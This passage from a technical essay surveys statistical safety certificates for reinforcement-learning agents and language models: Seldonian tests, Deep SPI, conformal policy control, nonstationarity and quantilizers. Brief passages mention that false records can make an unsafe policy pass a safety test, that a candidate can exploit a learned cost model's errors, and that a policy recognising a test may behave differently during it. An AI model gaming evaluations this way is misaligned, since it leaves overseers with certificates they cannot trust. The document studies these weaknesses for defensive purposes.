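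Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter that steers by choosing among nine combinations of thrust. The baseline was a partly trained DQN with some randomness added. They trained on data sets of 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps and ran the experiment 300 times. An ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average when its threshold was at least 1, and also in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8.

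Distance between states is a sensible measure of similarity in the chosen task, but it would be a poor one for camera images, since two pictures of the same scene can differ in nearly every pixel.

### Deep SPI

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) argue that counting visits can't work for large problems, so they use prediction errors instead. Their agent learns while it acts. One network, the encoder, compresses each observation into a short description called a latent state. Another predicts the reward and the next latent state. Together, the two networks form a world model, $\hat M$.

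The main danger is that the new policy goes where the old one rarely went. The model can be badly wrong there without much effect on its average error, because the data contain few such cases. Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit how far the policy can move in one update. Let $D$ be the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of any action. If $D<1/\gamma$, they prove that

$$\bigl|\mu(\pi,M)-\mu(\pi,\hat M)\bigr|\ \le\ T\,\frac{L_R/\gamma+K L_P}{1/D-\gamma},$$

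where $T$ is the old policy's average episode length, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the average errors in predicted rewards and next latent states under the old policy. $K$ limits how quickly the model's values can change between similar latent states. Applying the bound to both policies shows that a large enough improvement in the model is also an improvement in reality.

The theorem assumes a discount factor above 1/2, episodes that always end, and a model whose predictions change smoothly from one latent state to the next. It also uses the true average errors, which an agent can only estimate. An appendix adds a version with confidence bounds.

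The guarantee is hard to use for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice for video games, an update may raise an action's probability by at most about 1%. For $D=1.005$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound is about 200,000 times the combined prediction error $L_R/\gamma+KL_P$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return can't exceed 100, so the bound is trivial unless the combined error is below 0.0005.

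The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't enforce the limit on $D$. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to move beyond a chosen ratio but doesn't prevent it. PPO users often set this ratio to 1.1 or 1.2, well outside what the theorem allows at a discount factor of 0.99. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's prediction errors from the quantity that PPO maximizes, which discourages updates that would lead the policy to situations the model predicts poorly.

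On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains on similar prediction errors without limiting their effect on the policy. It also predicted transitions more accurately than DeepMDP. A variant called DreamSPI, which trains its policy entirely on episodes generated by the world model, learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. On Atari, DeepSPI uses an approximation motivated by a theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its safety there. The main results are scores and prediction errors, so they don't show how often an update made the policy worse.

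The bound matters for aspirations because it limits the gap in both directions, so an agent that planned for a target return in the world model could use it to limit how far it might miss in reality. But the agent would have to stay very close to its old policy, and the theorem also requires it to keep every action the old policy might take. An aspiration agent that mixes just two actions would usually violate this second requirement.

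### A safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues used the Seldonian split between candidate data and safety data to train three open language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. These models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward.

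The reward model was trained on judgements of helpfulness, and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. The average cost of the language model's responses must not exceed a threshold τ. During training, the algorithm adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average, so that the candidate is likely to pass the safety test. That test scores responses to held-out prompts and uses a *t*-test to compute an upper bound on the average cost.

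An episode here is one prompt and one response. The candidate can answer the held-out prompts itself, so the test needs no importance weights and the curse of horizon doesn't arise.

The guarantee is approximate for any finite number of prompts because it relies on a *t*-test. Hoeffding's inequality would give a finite-sample guarantee, but it requires bounded scores, and the cost model's scores are unbounded unless the designer imposes limits. Both versions assume that users send the same mix of prompts as in the data.

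Chittepu and colleagues checked the error rate by running 30 trials with the smallest model, each on 1,000 resampled training examples, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. Every candidate passed, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate would be below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the trials resampled the same records.

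They also compared the method with Safe RLHF, which imposes a similar constraint during training but has no safety test. They trained Llama3.2-3B once for each of five thresholds, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods met the three loosest thresholds, but only the Seldonian version met the two strictest. With a single run per threshold, this is at most weak evidence that the Seldonian version meets strict thresholds more reliably.

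Making the model safer didn't make it less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the Seldonian model's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged the response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

### Regulating an existing policy

A Seldonian test accepts or rejects a candidate as it stands. Conformal policy control, the method that Prinster and colleagues developed, instead adjusts how far an optimized policy $\pi$ may depart from a safe one, $\pi_0$. It needs no retraining. For a limit $\beta$, the regulated policy is

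$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\bigl(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the situation or prompt. Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action with probability 0.1 and a cautious one with probability 0.9, while the optimized policy uses 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta=2$, the bold action is capped at 0.2 and the cautious one stays at 0.4. After rescaling, the regulated policy takes the bold action one time in three.

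To choose $\beta$, the algorithm starts with a small value, where the regulated policy is almost the same as the safe one, and gradually raises it. At each step, it uses importance weights to estimate the risk from past data plus one imaginary record with the largest possible loss. It keeps the last $\beta$ before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α. A language model can then sample from the regulated policy by drawing responses from one of the two original policies and rejecting some of them.

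Conformal policy control, like the conformal risk control that it extends, limits only the mean risk over all data sets, whereas a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 must keep the risk at or below α on at least 95% of them. Neither guarantee implies the other. With α = 0.1, conformal policy control could produce a policy with zero risk from half of the data sets and a policy with a risk of 0.2 from the other half. The mean would be exactly 0.1, but the risk would exceed α on half of the data sets, which the Seldonian guarantee does not allow. A Seldonian algorithm could have a risk of 0.1 on 95% of data sets and 1 on the rest, for a mean of 0.145, which exceeds α.

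A limit on the mean takes less data to establish than a high-probability limit. Suppose losses are 0 or 1, all weights are equal, and the record contains no violations. Nine real records plus the imaginary one are enough for an estimated risk of 1/10. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.1 takes 29 real records, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^{n}$ is below 0.05. A limit on the mean may be enough for someone who deploys many policies and cares about total harm, but a household that will run the algorithm once has more reason to want the high-probability limit.

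Prinster and colleagues prove their result for finite samples, but the limit is slightly above α:

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced by another. The theorem requires a safe policy whose true risk is at most α, and exact importance weights. Those weights involve every possible ordering of the data and are too expensive to compute, so the implementation approximates them. The theorem is a finite-sample result, and the implemented algorithm follows it approximately.

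In one experiment, a transformer with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic test that imitates protein design. Without regulation, the share of infeasible designs quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control limited this share, and with tolerances above 0.6 the regulated model found slightly better designs than the unregulated one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. However, a tolerance of 0.6 is far too high for most safety problems. In a second experiment, a regulated algorithm chose which data to learn from in three regression tasks. It kept the risk of infeasible choices at the target of 0.2 while its prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unregulated algorithm.

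A related method from the same paper filtered claims in medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It chooses a confidence threshold and deletes claims that fall below it, without changing the policy. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those it kept was at or below each target. It also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including one with a high-probability guarantee.

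### A target range for a learned agent

None of these methods certifies that a neural agent's expected return lies between two limits, and two searches of the literature on aspiration-based agents found no work that does. Such a certificate may exist under another name, for example in research on constrained reinforcement learning or control. Dima and colleagues cite an earlier learning method that aims for a convex set of expected returns, which could be a range. Its bound on the distance to that set depends on the number of training iterations, whereas a certificate would come from testing the finished policy on data.

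For language models that answer one prompt at a time, the missing step is small. Suppose a company wants its model to refer between 2% and 4% of customer questions to a human, because a lower rate would leave difficult cases unattended and a higher one would overwhelm the staff. It could test the model on 4,000 held-out questions, as many examples as Chittepu and colleagues reserved for their safety test. With δ = 0.05 and exact binomial tests, which are valid for any sample size, the model passes if it refers between 96 and 139 of them. A model with a true referral rate of 3% would pass about 95% of the time.

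The same test would take 4,000 days of running time for an agent that works on each task for a day, although many copies of the agent could share the work if their tasks were independent.

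## When does a correctly computed certificate mislead?

The δ on a certificate limits only the chance that an unlucky sample gives a wrong result in a single run of a test whose assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, even a correctly computed certificate can be wrong. For example, a company that certifies its model's referral rate in March will probably still rely on the certificate in June, after several model updates and with different customers.

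### Testing again and again

Users of a learning agent rarely want to stop after one improvement. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues therefore also present DAEDALUS, an algorithm that repeats the search and the safety test indefinitely. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the listed policy with the best predicted return for a fixed number of episodes.
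2. Add one fifth of these episodes to the training data and the rest to the test data.
3. Find a candidate using the training data, and test it on the test data.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every listed policy, add it to the list and delete the test data.

In each round, the probability of accepting an unacceptable policy is at most δ, so over $k$ rounds the probability of accepting at least one is at most $k\delta$. The 2015 paper printed this limit as 2δ, which does not grow with the number of rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected it to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake. At δ = 0.05, the misprinted limit stays at 10%, while the correct one reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Thomas notes that $k\delta$ may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be $1-(1-\delta)^k$,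 but they share training data, and he leaves open whether this smaller limit still holds.

If the algorithm deletes its test data after every success, it has to start collecting again. DAEDALUS2 keeps the data, so its test set grows from round to round. But the old test data influenced which policy ran next, and that policy produced some of the training data behind the next candidate. The candidate therefore depends on data that the algorithm will use to test it, so the candidate's weighted returns may no longer average to its true expected return.

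Thomas and colleagues accept this bias because they expect it to be small compared with the caution built into their strict bound. With 200 mountain-car episodes and one of the approximate bounds, DAEDALUS2 reached a normalized return of 0.7 to 0.86, a considerable gain over the return of about 0.6 from a single run of the search and test. The error rates reported earlier, below 0.6%, support their judgement, but mountain car is a favourable case. The initial policy is so poor that few candidates are worse, and an algorithm can only make an error when it has an unacceptable candidate.

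### Collecting more data after an inconclusive test

A household whose plan gets an NSF may also record more trips and test the same plan again. This invalidates an ordinary bound, just as stopping early does. The betting bounds described earlier stay valid because they form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(L_n\le\mu\le U_n\ \text{for every } n\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

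An ordinary confidence interval guarantees coverage only for each $n$ separately, whereas a confidence sequence guarantees it for all $n$ at once. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* applies this to "gated deployment", in which a new policy stays out of use while the current one collects data. The new policy takes over once the data are sufficient to reject the hypothesis that the current one is better.

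*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* extends these bounds to behaviour policies that change in response to earlier data, as in DAEDALUS2. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) similarly lets auditors choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any time, while keeping the probability of error at or below α.

Anytime-valid bounds would remove only part of DAEDALUS2's problem, because they still require choosing each candidate without looking at the data that will test it. A candidate proposed later needs its own betting test, which uses only episodes recorded after the choice, and the household must give that test a share of δ.

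### A new target every week

An agent that gets a new target every week combines these difficulties. If the household certifies each week's plan at δ = 0.05, it could certify up to 2.6 off-target plans a year on average. If the errors were independent and occurred at the full permitted rate, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%.

To keep the total for the year at 5%, the household could test each plan at level 0.05/52. The minimum number of recorded random trips needed to test the bus plan for a range of 2.5 ± 0.25 apples then rises from 3,896 to 9,035. This correction assumes that the record does not influence the choice of plans, which is easy to violate. If a plan fails its test, the household uses a fallback, ends the week with a different number of apples and sets a different target. Next week's plan then depends on the record, much as in DAEDALUS2.

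A fixed menu solves this problem. The household lists 13 targets in advance, from 0 to 6 apples in steps of a half, fixes a plan for each, and tests each plan at level 0.05/13. If every plan is as hard to certify as the bus plan, this takes 7,232 trips. The household can then choose from the certified plans in any order for any number of weeks, because this requires no new tests. Its targets must come from the menu, however. The bounds for a menu can also be anytime-valid. In a simulated example, *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* tracks six policies at once over 5,000 observations and rules out the clearly inferior ones early.

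An estimated model covers all targets, including those not on any menu. With the 415 rides from the earlier example, every bus plan comes within a tenth of its target. If the household wants to update the estimate after every ride, it needs a confidence sequence for the arrival probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs such sequences for the transition probabilities of an MDP. By our calculation, an anytime-valid version of Hoeffding's inequality, tuned to be tightest at about this sample size, needs about 520 rides instead of 415.

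The total probability of error then stays at 5% no matter how many weeks pass. But if the estimate is wrong, the bus plans miss their target in the same direction every week, so the misses no longer cancel out.

### When the environment changes

All the certificates so far assume that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues state this assumption and say their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes. They add that the error from a *t*-test may be minor compared with the error from a changing environment.

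Suppose the bus becomes less reliable while the household records its trips, with the probability of arrival falling steadily from 3/4 to 7/12. The average probability over the record is 2/3, so the bus plan averages 2.5 apples per trip and can pass the test. But by the end of the record, the plan brings only 2.19 apples per trip, which is out of range. More data can make this worse, because a longer record includes older trips. At one trip a week, the 3,840 trips needed for a reliable certificate would take 74 years.

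A range is also more fragile than a floor. If the bus becomes more reliable, a plan that met the floor still meets it, but one that met the range can exceed its upper limit. For example, at an arrival probability of 0.8, the bus plan averages three apples.

No method can allow for arbitrary change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, first consider limiting how much the transition probabilities can change from one episode to the next, but this helps little. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1, and an L1 change of 0.01 per episode, a policy's expected return can still change by 3.8 per episode. Returns lie between −20 and 20, so after 11 episodes the limit allows any possible return.

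They assume instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses importance weights to estimate how a policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the errors around the curve at random and refits the curve. The existing policy's future performance is uncertain too, so SPIN switches only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the existing policy's upper bound.

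SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each algorithm chose a policy worse than the existing one; the permitted rate was 5%.

| Algorithm | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

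The ordinary safety test did worst when change was slow, because slow change is hard to notice. Fast change makes the estimates so variable that few candidates pass. SPIN stayed close to 5% but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because SPIN's guarantee is only asymptotic.

When nothing changed, SPIN's average improvement over the existing policy was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. SPIN also requires the trend to have no sudden jumps and to fit the chosen type of curve. The agent's own actions must not cause the change, which rules out, for example, a recommender system that shapes its users' interests.

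### Noticing a sudden change

A household can watch for sudden changes that it can't forecast. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the betting argument to systems in use. A barrier certificate is a function meant to show that a system will stay out of an unsafe region. The monitor raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence against the certificate reaches 1/α, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

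For the bus plan to average at least 2.25 apples, the bus must arrive with probability at least 0.6. A gambler who bets against this could multiply their wealth by 3/2 whenever the bus fails and by 2/3 whenever it arrives. If the true probability has dropped to 0.4, the gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 37 rides, which is enough to reject the 0.6 minimum at α = 0.05. Detecting the drop takes far fewer rides than certifying a plan because the change is large.

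But the gambler loses money while the bus is reliable. After 100 rides with an arrival probability of 2/3, the gambler typically has only about a millionth of the initial wealth left, and detecting the same drop then takes about 200 rides. The household can start a new gambler every few months, but the gamblers have to share α. The household also needs a second set of gamblers to detect when the bus becomes too reliable.

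### When the mix of situations shifts

Sometimes the environment responds as before, but some situations become more common. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, study this for classifiers. They assume that the proportions of one recorded attribute change, such as the share of each sex among university applicants, while the distribution of everything else within each group stays the same. The user gives either the new proportions or an interval for each.

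If the new proportions are known, the Shifty algorithms reweight the records to match them. For example, records from a group whose share will double get twice the weight. If the user gives only intervals for the proportions, Shifty finds the proportions within those intervals that give the highest upper bound on unfair behaviour, and returns the classifier only if it passes the fairness test at those proportions.

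Giguere and colleagues tested a *t*-test version of Shifty on US census data and on the Brazilian student records from the earlier fairness experiments. Existing algorithms, including ordinary Seldonian ones, sometimes violated the fairness constraints after the shift, but Shifty's classifiers didn't. With enough data, its classifiers were also as accurate as those from the existing algorithms, and it rarely returned NSF.

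The same idea applies to the apple agent. Suppose again that half of all recorded days are dry, and that the bus arrives with probability 5/6 on dry days and 1/2 on wet ones. The bus plan then averages 2.5 apples, but it would average 2.25 if 70% of days were wet and 2.75 if 30% were. If the household knows only that between 30% and 70% of days will be wet, the plan's worst-case average is at the edge of the target range, and no amount of data will be enough to certify the plan reliably.

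An interval from 40% to 60% leaves 0.125 apples for statistical error. With the extra spread from reweighting, Hoeffding's inequality then requires at least 4,970 trips instead of 863. The household must also have recorded the weather. The guarantee no longer applies if the bus company changes its timetable, because the arrival probabilities then change within each kind of weather.

### False records

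Safety tests assume that the records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how many false records it takes for a policy worse than the baseline to pass. They used a small gridworld and the insulin simulator, with 1,500 genuine records each. It took either one false record or 49, about 3% of the data, depending on how the test estimated returns. Importance weights cause much of this fragility, since a few records with large weights can outweigh all the others. Ozisik and Thomas point out that the errors need not be deliberate, since an incorrectly configured insulin pump could produce this many bad records in a morning.

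Their defence, Panacea, caps the importance weights. It calculates the cap from the largest number of false records the user expects and the most the user will let them raise the lower bound. In one insulin experiment, the cap raised the number of false records needed to mislead the algorithm from one to 65. The cap also reduces the weights of some genuine records, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often. The protection no longer holds if the user underestimates the number of false records.

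The household can do the calculation directly if it tests a plan on trips made under that plan. Each false record can shift the total by at most six apples, so if 1% of records are false, the average shifts by at most 0.06 apples. For a range of 2.5 ± 0.25, this leaves 0.19 apples for statistical error and raises the minimum number of trips from 863 to 1,494. If more than one record in 24 could be false, no number of trips is enough.

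### When the test differs from use

Importance weights are correct only if the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct. An agent can record its probabilities, but doctors and other people who produced old data never had explicit ones, so theirs must be estimated. Chandak and colleagues warn that this estimation can bias the results and lead to more safety violations. If every estimated probability is 5% too low, the weights for 20-step episodes are about 2.8 times too large.

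Similarly, a test on simulated trips certifies only how the plan performs with the simulated bus, so Tangri and Calliess test on real episodes, although these take longer to collect.

The measure can also be wrong. Chittepu and colleagues use the same learned cost model in training and in the safety test, so holding out prompts doesn't prevent the candidate from exploiting that model's errors. People could judge a sample of the held-out responses instead, though that would take time.

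A policy that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. If it does, even a perfect estimate of its average performance in tests would not show how it behaves in use.

### The exact guarantee under the same conditions

Heitzig's guarantee also fails in most of these cases. If the bus becomes less reliable or the model's probabilities come from false records, the agent plans with a wrong model and misses its target. The theorem holds only if the model is correct and gives no probability that it is, so it provides no error rate. A certificate has an error rate, but it covers only sampling error. After the bus has changed, "95% confidence" is no better justified than the agent's reliance on its old model, and the number may make people less likely to check.

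Repeated use is an exception, because a correct model covers every target in every week and no probability of error accumulates. A model is also easier to repair than a certificate when people know what has changed. If the household learns that a new timetable has cut the bus's arrival probability from 2/3 to 1/2, it can correct that one number. The agent then aims for five apples at the market instead of 3.75, which brings its average back to the target. The old plan would average only 1.875 apples, so its certificate is useless, and certifying the new plan with Hoeffding's inequality would take at least another 863 trips.

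## Does a certified average deliver the restraint that aspirations are meant to give?

Even a certificate that avoids all these problems covers only an average. The apple agent's three plans from the first section all average 2.5 apples, but their variances are 1.25 for walking or staying in, 4.25 for the bus, and 8.75 for maximizing with probability 5/12 and otherwise minimizing. The last is close to 9, the highest variance possible for returns between 0 and 6. Yet after 3,840 trips, each plan passes the two-sided test for 2.5 ± 0.25 apples at least 95% of the time, and the household gets the same certificate for all three.

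A household with a storeroom may not mind returns that vary around the average. But in Heitzig's climate example, the agent randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, and no later episode can make up for the first.

The exact guarantee does not ensure restraint either, because Heitzig's theorem holds for any pair of under- and over-achieving actions, including the most drastic ones. An aspiration agent's restraint has to come from how it chooses among the permitted actions.

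### Secondary criteria

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice. They are heuristics, without a proof that they make the agent safe.

One is to keep the variance low. An agent with a model can work backwards through the episode to compute $M$, the expected square of its future return:

$$M(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[f(s,a,s')^2+2f(s,a,s')\,V(s')+M(s')\bigr].$$

Here $V(s')$ and $M(s')$ describe what the agent will achieve under its own later choices. Subtracting the square of the expected return from $M$ gives the variance. For the bus plan, $M$ is 10.5, and 10.5 − 2.5² = 4.25. To use less computation, the agent can look only one step ahead and prefer actions whose aspiration stays close to the current one. In the apple example, this shortcut leads to the wrong plan. The bus keeps the aspiration at 2.5, whereas walking changes it to 3 and staying in changes it to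 0, so the agent takes the bus and gets more than three times the variance of walking or staying in.

Another criterion, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the highest entropy that any policy could produce from a given state:

$$H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[H(s')-\ln P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr],\qquad H(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

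with $H=0$ at the end of the episode. Staying in scores 0, walking scores 0.69 because the agent can still choose between one and two packs, and the bus scores 1.10 because its arrival is uncertain as well.

The agent can also stay close to a default policy $\pi_0$, perhaps one learned by watching people. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\sum_t\ln\bigl(\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)\bigr)$ over episodes of the agent's policy $\pi$. The table compares the three plans with two defaults. One is the random policy from the earlier record, and the other is a careful shopper who walks on 70% of days, takes the bus on 10%, stays in on 20%, and buys one pack nine times in ten.

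| Plan averaging 2.5 apples | Variance | Divergence from random policy | Divergence from careful shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay in | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Bus | 4.25 | 1.19 | 2.36 |
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 8.75 | 0.71 | 1.37 |

The most erratic plan is the closest to the random policy, so this criterion is only as good as the default.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these scores, because optimizing a safety measure can also have unintended results. Their agent instead draws its freely chosen action with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\sum_j\alpha_j g_j(a))$, where the $g_j$ are the scores, the $\alpha_j$ are their weights and β sets how strongly the weighted scores count. With the disordering potential alone and β = 1, the agent draws staying in with probability 6/11, walking with 3/11 and the bus with 2/11. It then mixes in a counteracting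 action to meet the aspiration. Dima and colleagues argue that randomness is itself a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

A household without a model can't compute the disordering potential. The divergence from a default is easier to compute, because it depends only on action probabilities that the agent can record. The household could certify a limit on the average divergence in the same way as a limit on apples, provided the probability ratios are bounded.

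### What a Seldonian search rewards

The usual Seldonian algorithm, as Thomas and colleagues designed it, chooses a candidate policy by maximizing the user's objective over the policies predicted to pass the safety test.

Suppose the household requires an average between 2.25 and 2.75 apples and, to save battery, asks the agent to go out as rarely as possible. A day out brings in at most six apples, so the plan that averages 2.5 apples with the fewest outings walks to the market on five days in twelve, buys two packs each time, and stays in on the other days. This is the plan that randomizes between maximizing and minimizing. The constraint allows this erratic plan and the objective favors it, even though the household never asked for erratic behavior.

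The search also pushes the average towards the edge of the range. With more data, the agent can approach 2.25 apples by going out on only three days in eight. Thomas and colleagues describe the same tendency in their grade-prediction algorithms. With plenty of data, the algorithms settle on a level of unfairness just below the limit, although the real goal is as little unfairness as possible. They remedy this by adding a penalty for unfairness to the objective. A badly chosen penalty can't make the algorithm break the limit, because the safety test still applies, but the user must know which harm to penalize.

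The search can also make the test less reliable. A strict bound holds whichever policy the search proposes, but the *t*-test can pass an unacceptable policy whose rare bad outcomes are missing from the sample. Such policies tend to look best in the candidate data, so a maximizing search is more likely to propose them.

### Choosing a candidate without maximizing

The safety guarantee doesn't require a maximizing search. One alternative is a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected return and picks at random from the top few percent. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's work on this idea. It illustrates what can go wrong with maximization using an agent that earns money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

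We can adapt this idea to the choice of a candidate:

1. Generate many plans from a source the household trusts, such as small variations on how people shop.
2. Use the candidate data to discard every plan that isn't predicted to pass comfortably.
3. Draw one of the remaining plans at random.
4. Run the safety test on it as usual.

Suppose 100 plans remain after the second step, and the one with the highest score does serious harm that nobody measures. A maximizing search picks it every time. A random draw from all 100 picks it 1% of the time, and a random draw from the ten best picks it 10%. If the scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, the average score is about 50 for a draw from all the plans and 95 for a draw from the ten best.

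More generally, if the plans that remain make up a share $q$ of the base distribution, none of them becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. The expected unmeasured harm is then at most $1/q$ times that of a plan drawn from the whole base distribution. This bound is useful only if most plans in the base distribution are harmless.

The household gives up some of its objective and may get NSF more often, since a random plan is rarely the easiest one to certify. Giving up some of the objective matters little for an aspiration, because the main goal is to be within the range and every plan that passes achieves that. The household sacrifices only secondary wishes, such as a full battery.

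### Limiting the variance

If the household dislikes erratic plans, it can add a constraint on the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound on the standard deviation σ of independent, bounded values. For returns between 0 and 6 and a sample standard deviation $s$, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sigma\ \le\ s+6\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

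Suppose the limit on the variance is 4, so σ may be at most 2. With typical data and δ = 0.05, 279 trips are enough for the plan of walking or staying in to pass, and about 1,110 trips give it a 95% chance of passing. The other two plans violate the limit. The test of the average already needs 3,840 trips, so this constraint requires no extra data.

With a variance limit of 2, the number of trips needed rises from 279 to about 2,460. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) gives a tighter bound that also uses an estimate of how much the squared deviations vary. As the sample grows, the bound's width approaches that of an ideal bound that uses the true value instead of an estimate. By our calculation, the ideal bound would need only about 130 trips here, although the real one would need more. A version of the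 paper's bound stays valid even if the household checks it after every trip.

Data from another policy make the variance harder to bound. Importance weights correct the mean of the returns but not their spread. The bus plan's weighted returns have a variance of 23, for example, while the plan itself has a variance of 4.25. Chandak and colleagues, who also developed the mirrored upper bound on the mean, use the identity

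$$\sigma^2(\pi_e)=\mathbb E[wR^2]-\bigl(\mathbb E[wR]\bigr)^2.$$

They compute an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second, and split δ between them. If the household applies this to the record of random trips, using Hoeffding's inequality for both terms, it needs about 10,450 trips instead of 279 to certify that walking or staying in has a variance below 4. In their simulations, the strict intervals could be much wider than bootstrap intervals, which sometimes failed more often than δ allows. As with the mean, the noise grows exponentially with episode length.

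### Limiting the whole distribution

A single method can bound the variance and every other property of the returns. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the probability that the return is at most ν, for every ν:

$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{R_i\le\nu\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the return is at most ν and 0 otherwise. They bound this probability at several points, dividing δ among them. Since the true curve never falls as ν rises, these bounds extend to a band that contains the whole curve with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound the variance, the median or anything else, they search the band for the distributions that make it largest and smallest. All these bounds hold at once, so the household can choose which ones to look at after seeing the data.

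When the agent follows the plan itself, a simpler band extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ above and below the observed curve. After 3,840 trips, this margin is 2.2 percentage points. With typical data, the household learns that walking or staying in leaves it without apples on at most 18.9% of days and brings six apples on at most 2.2%. The true figures are 33% and 17% for the bus plan, and 58% and 42% for the plan that maximizes or minimizes. A household that allows at most 25% of days without apples and 10% with six would accept only the plan of walking or staying in.

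In three simulated tasks, the universal method's bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a method designed for the mean alone. It often needed only a tenth as much data as the earlier variance method to bound the variance. It still needed more data to bound the variance and the average of the worst outcomes than to bound the median, because the first two depend on rare, extreme returns.

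### Rare disasters

Rare events are the most expensive to rule out. Suppose the agent might cause a road accident, with probability $p$ on each trip. The chance of seeing no accident in $n$ independent trips is $(1-p)^n$. If none occurs, the household can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

$$p\ \le\ 1-\delta^{1/n}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is about $3/n$ for δ = 0.05.

| Accident rate to certify | Trips without an accident | At one trip a week |
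|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 58 years |
| At most 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 57,600 years |

Even a plan with a true accident rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one accident in 2,995 trips, and a single accident would make it fail the test for 1 in 1,000. If the data come from another policy and no episode is more than $W$ times as likely under the plan as in the data, the bound becomes $3W/n$.

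Knowing how accidents happen can reduce these numbers. If an accident requires two independent failures, about 3,700 trials for each, with no failures, are enough to put both probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and therefore the accident rate below 1 in a million. But the failures must be independent, which is hard to confirm if they never occur together in the data. An exact guarantee has the same difficulty, because its model must contain the correct accident probability.

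### Harms that nobody measures

The household can also add constraints on money spent, time away, noise and anything else it can measure. As with the two-sided test, each constraint keeps its own level δ. Suppose there are 100 metrics, each with the same relative width as the apple range, and a plan falls in the middle of every range. By the earlier Hoeffding calculation, the household needs about 6,120 trips to give this plan a 95% chance of passing every test, compared with 3,840 for apples alone.

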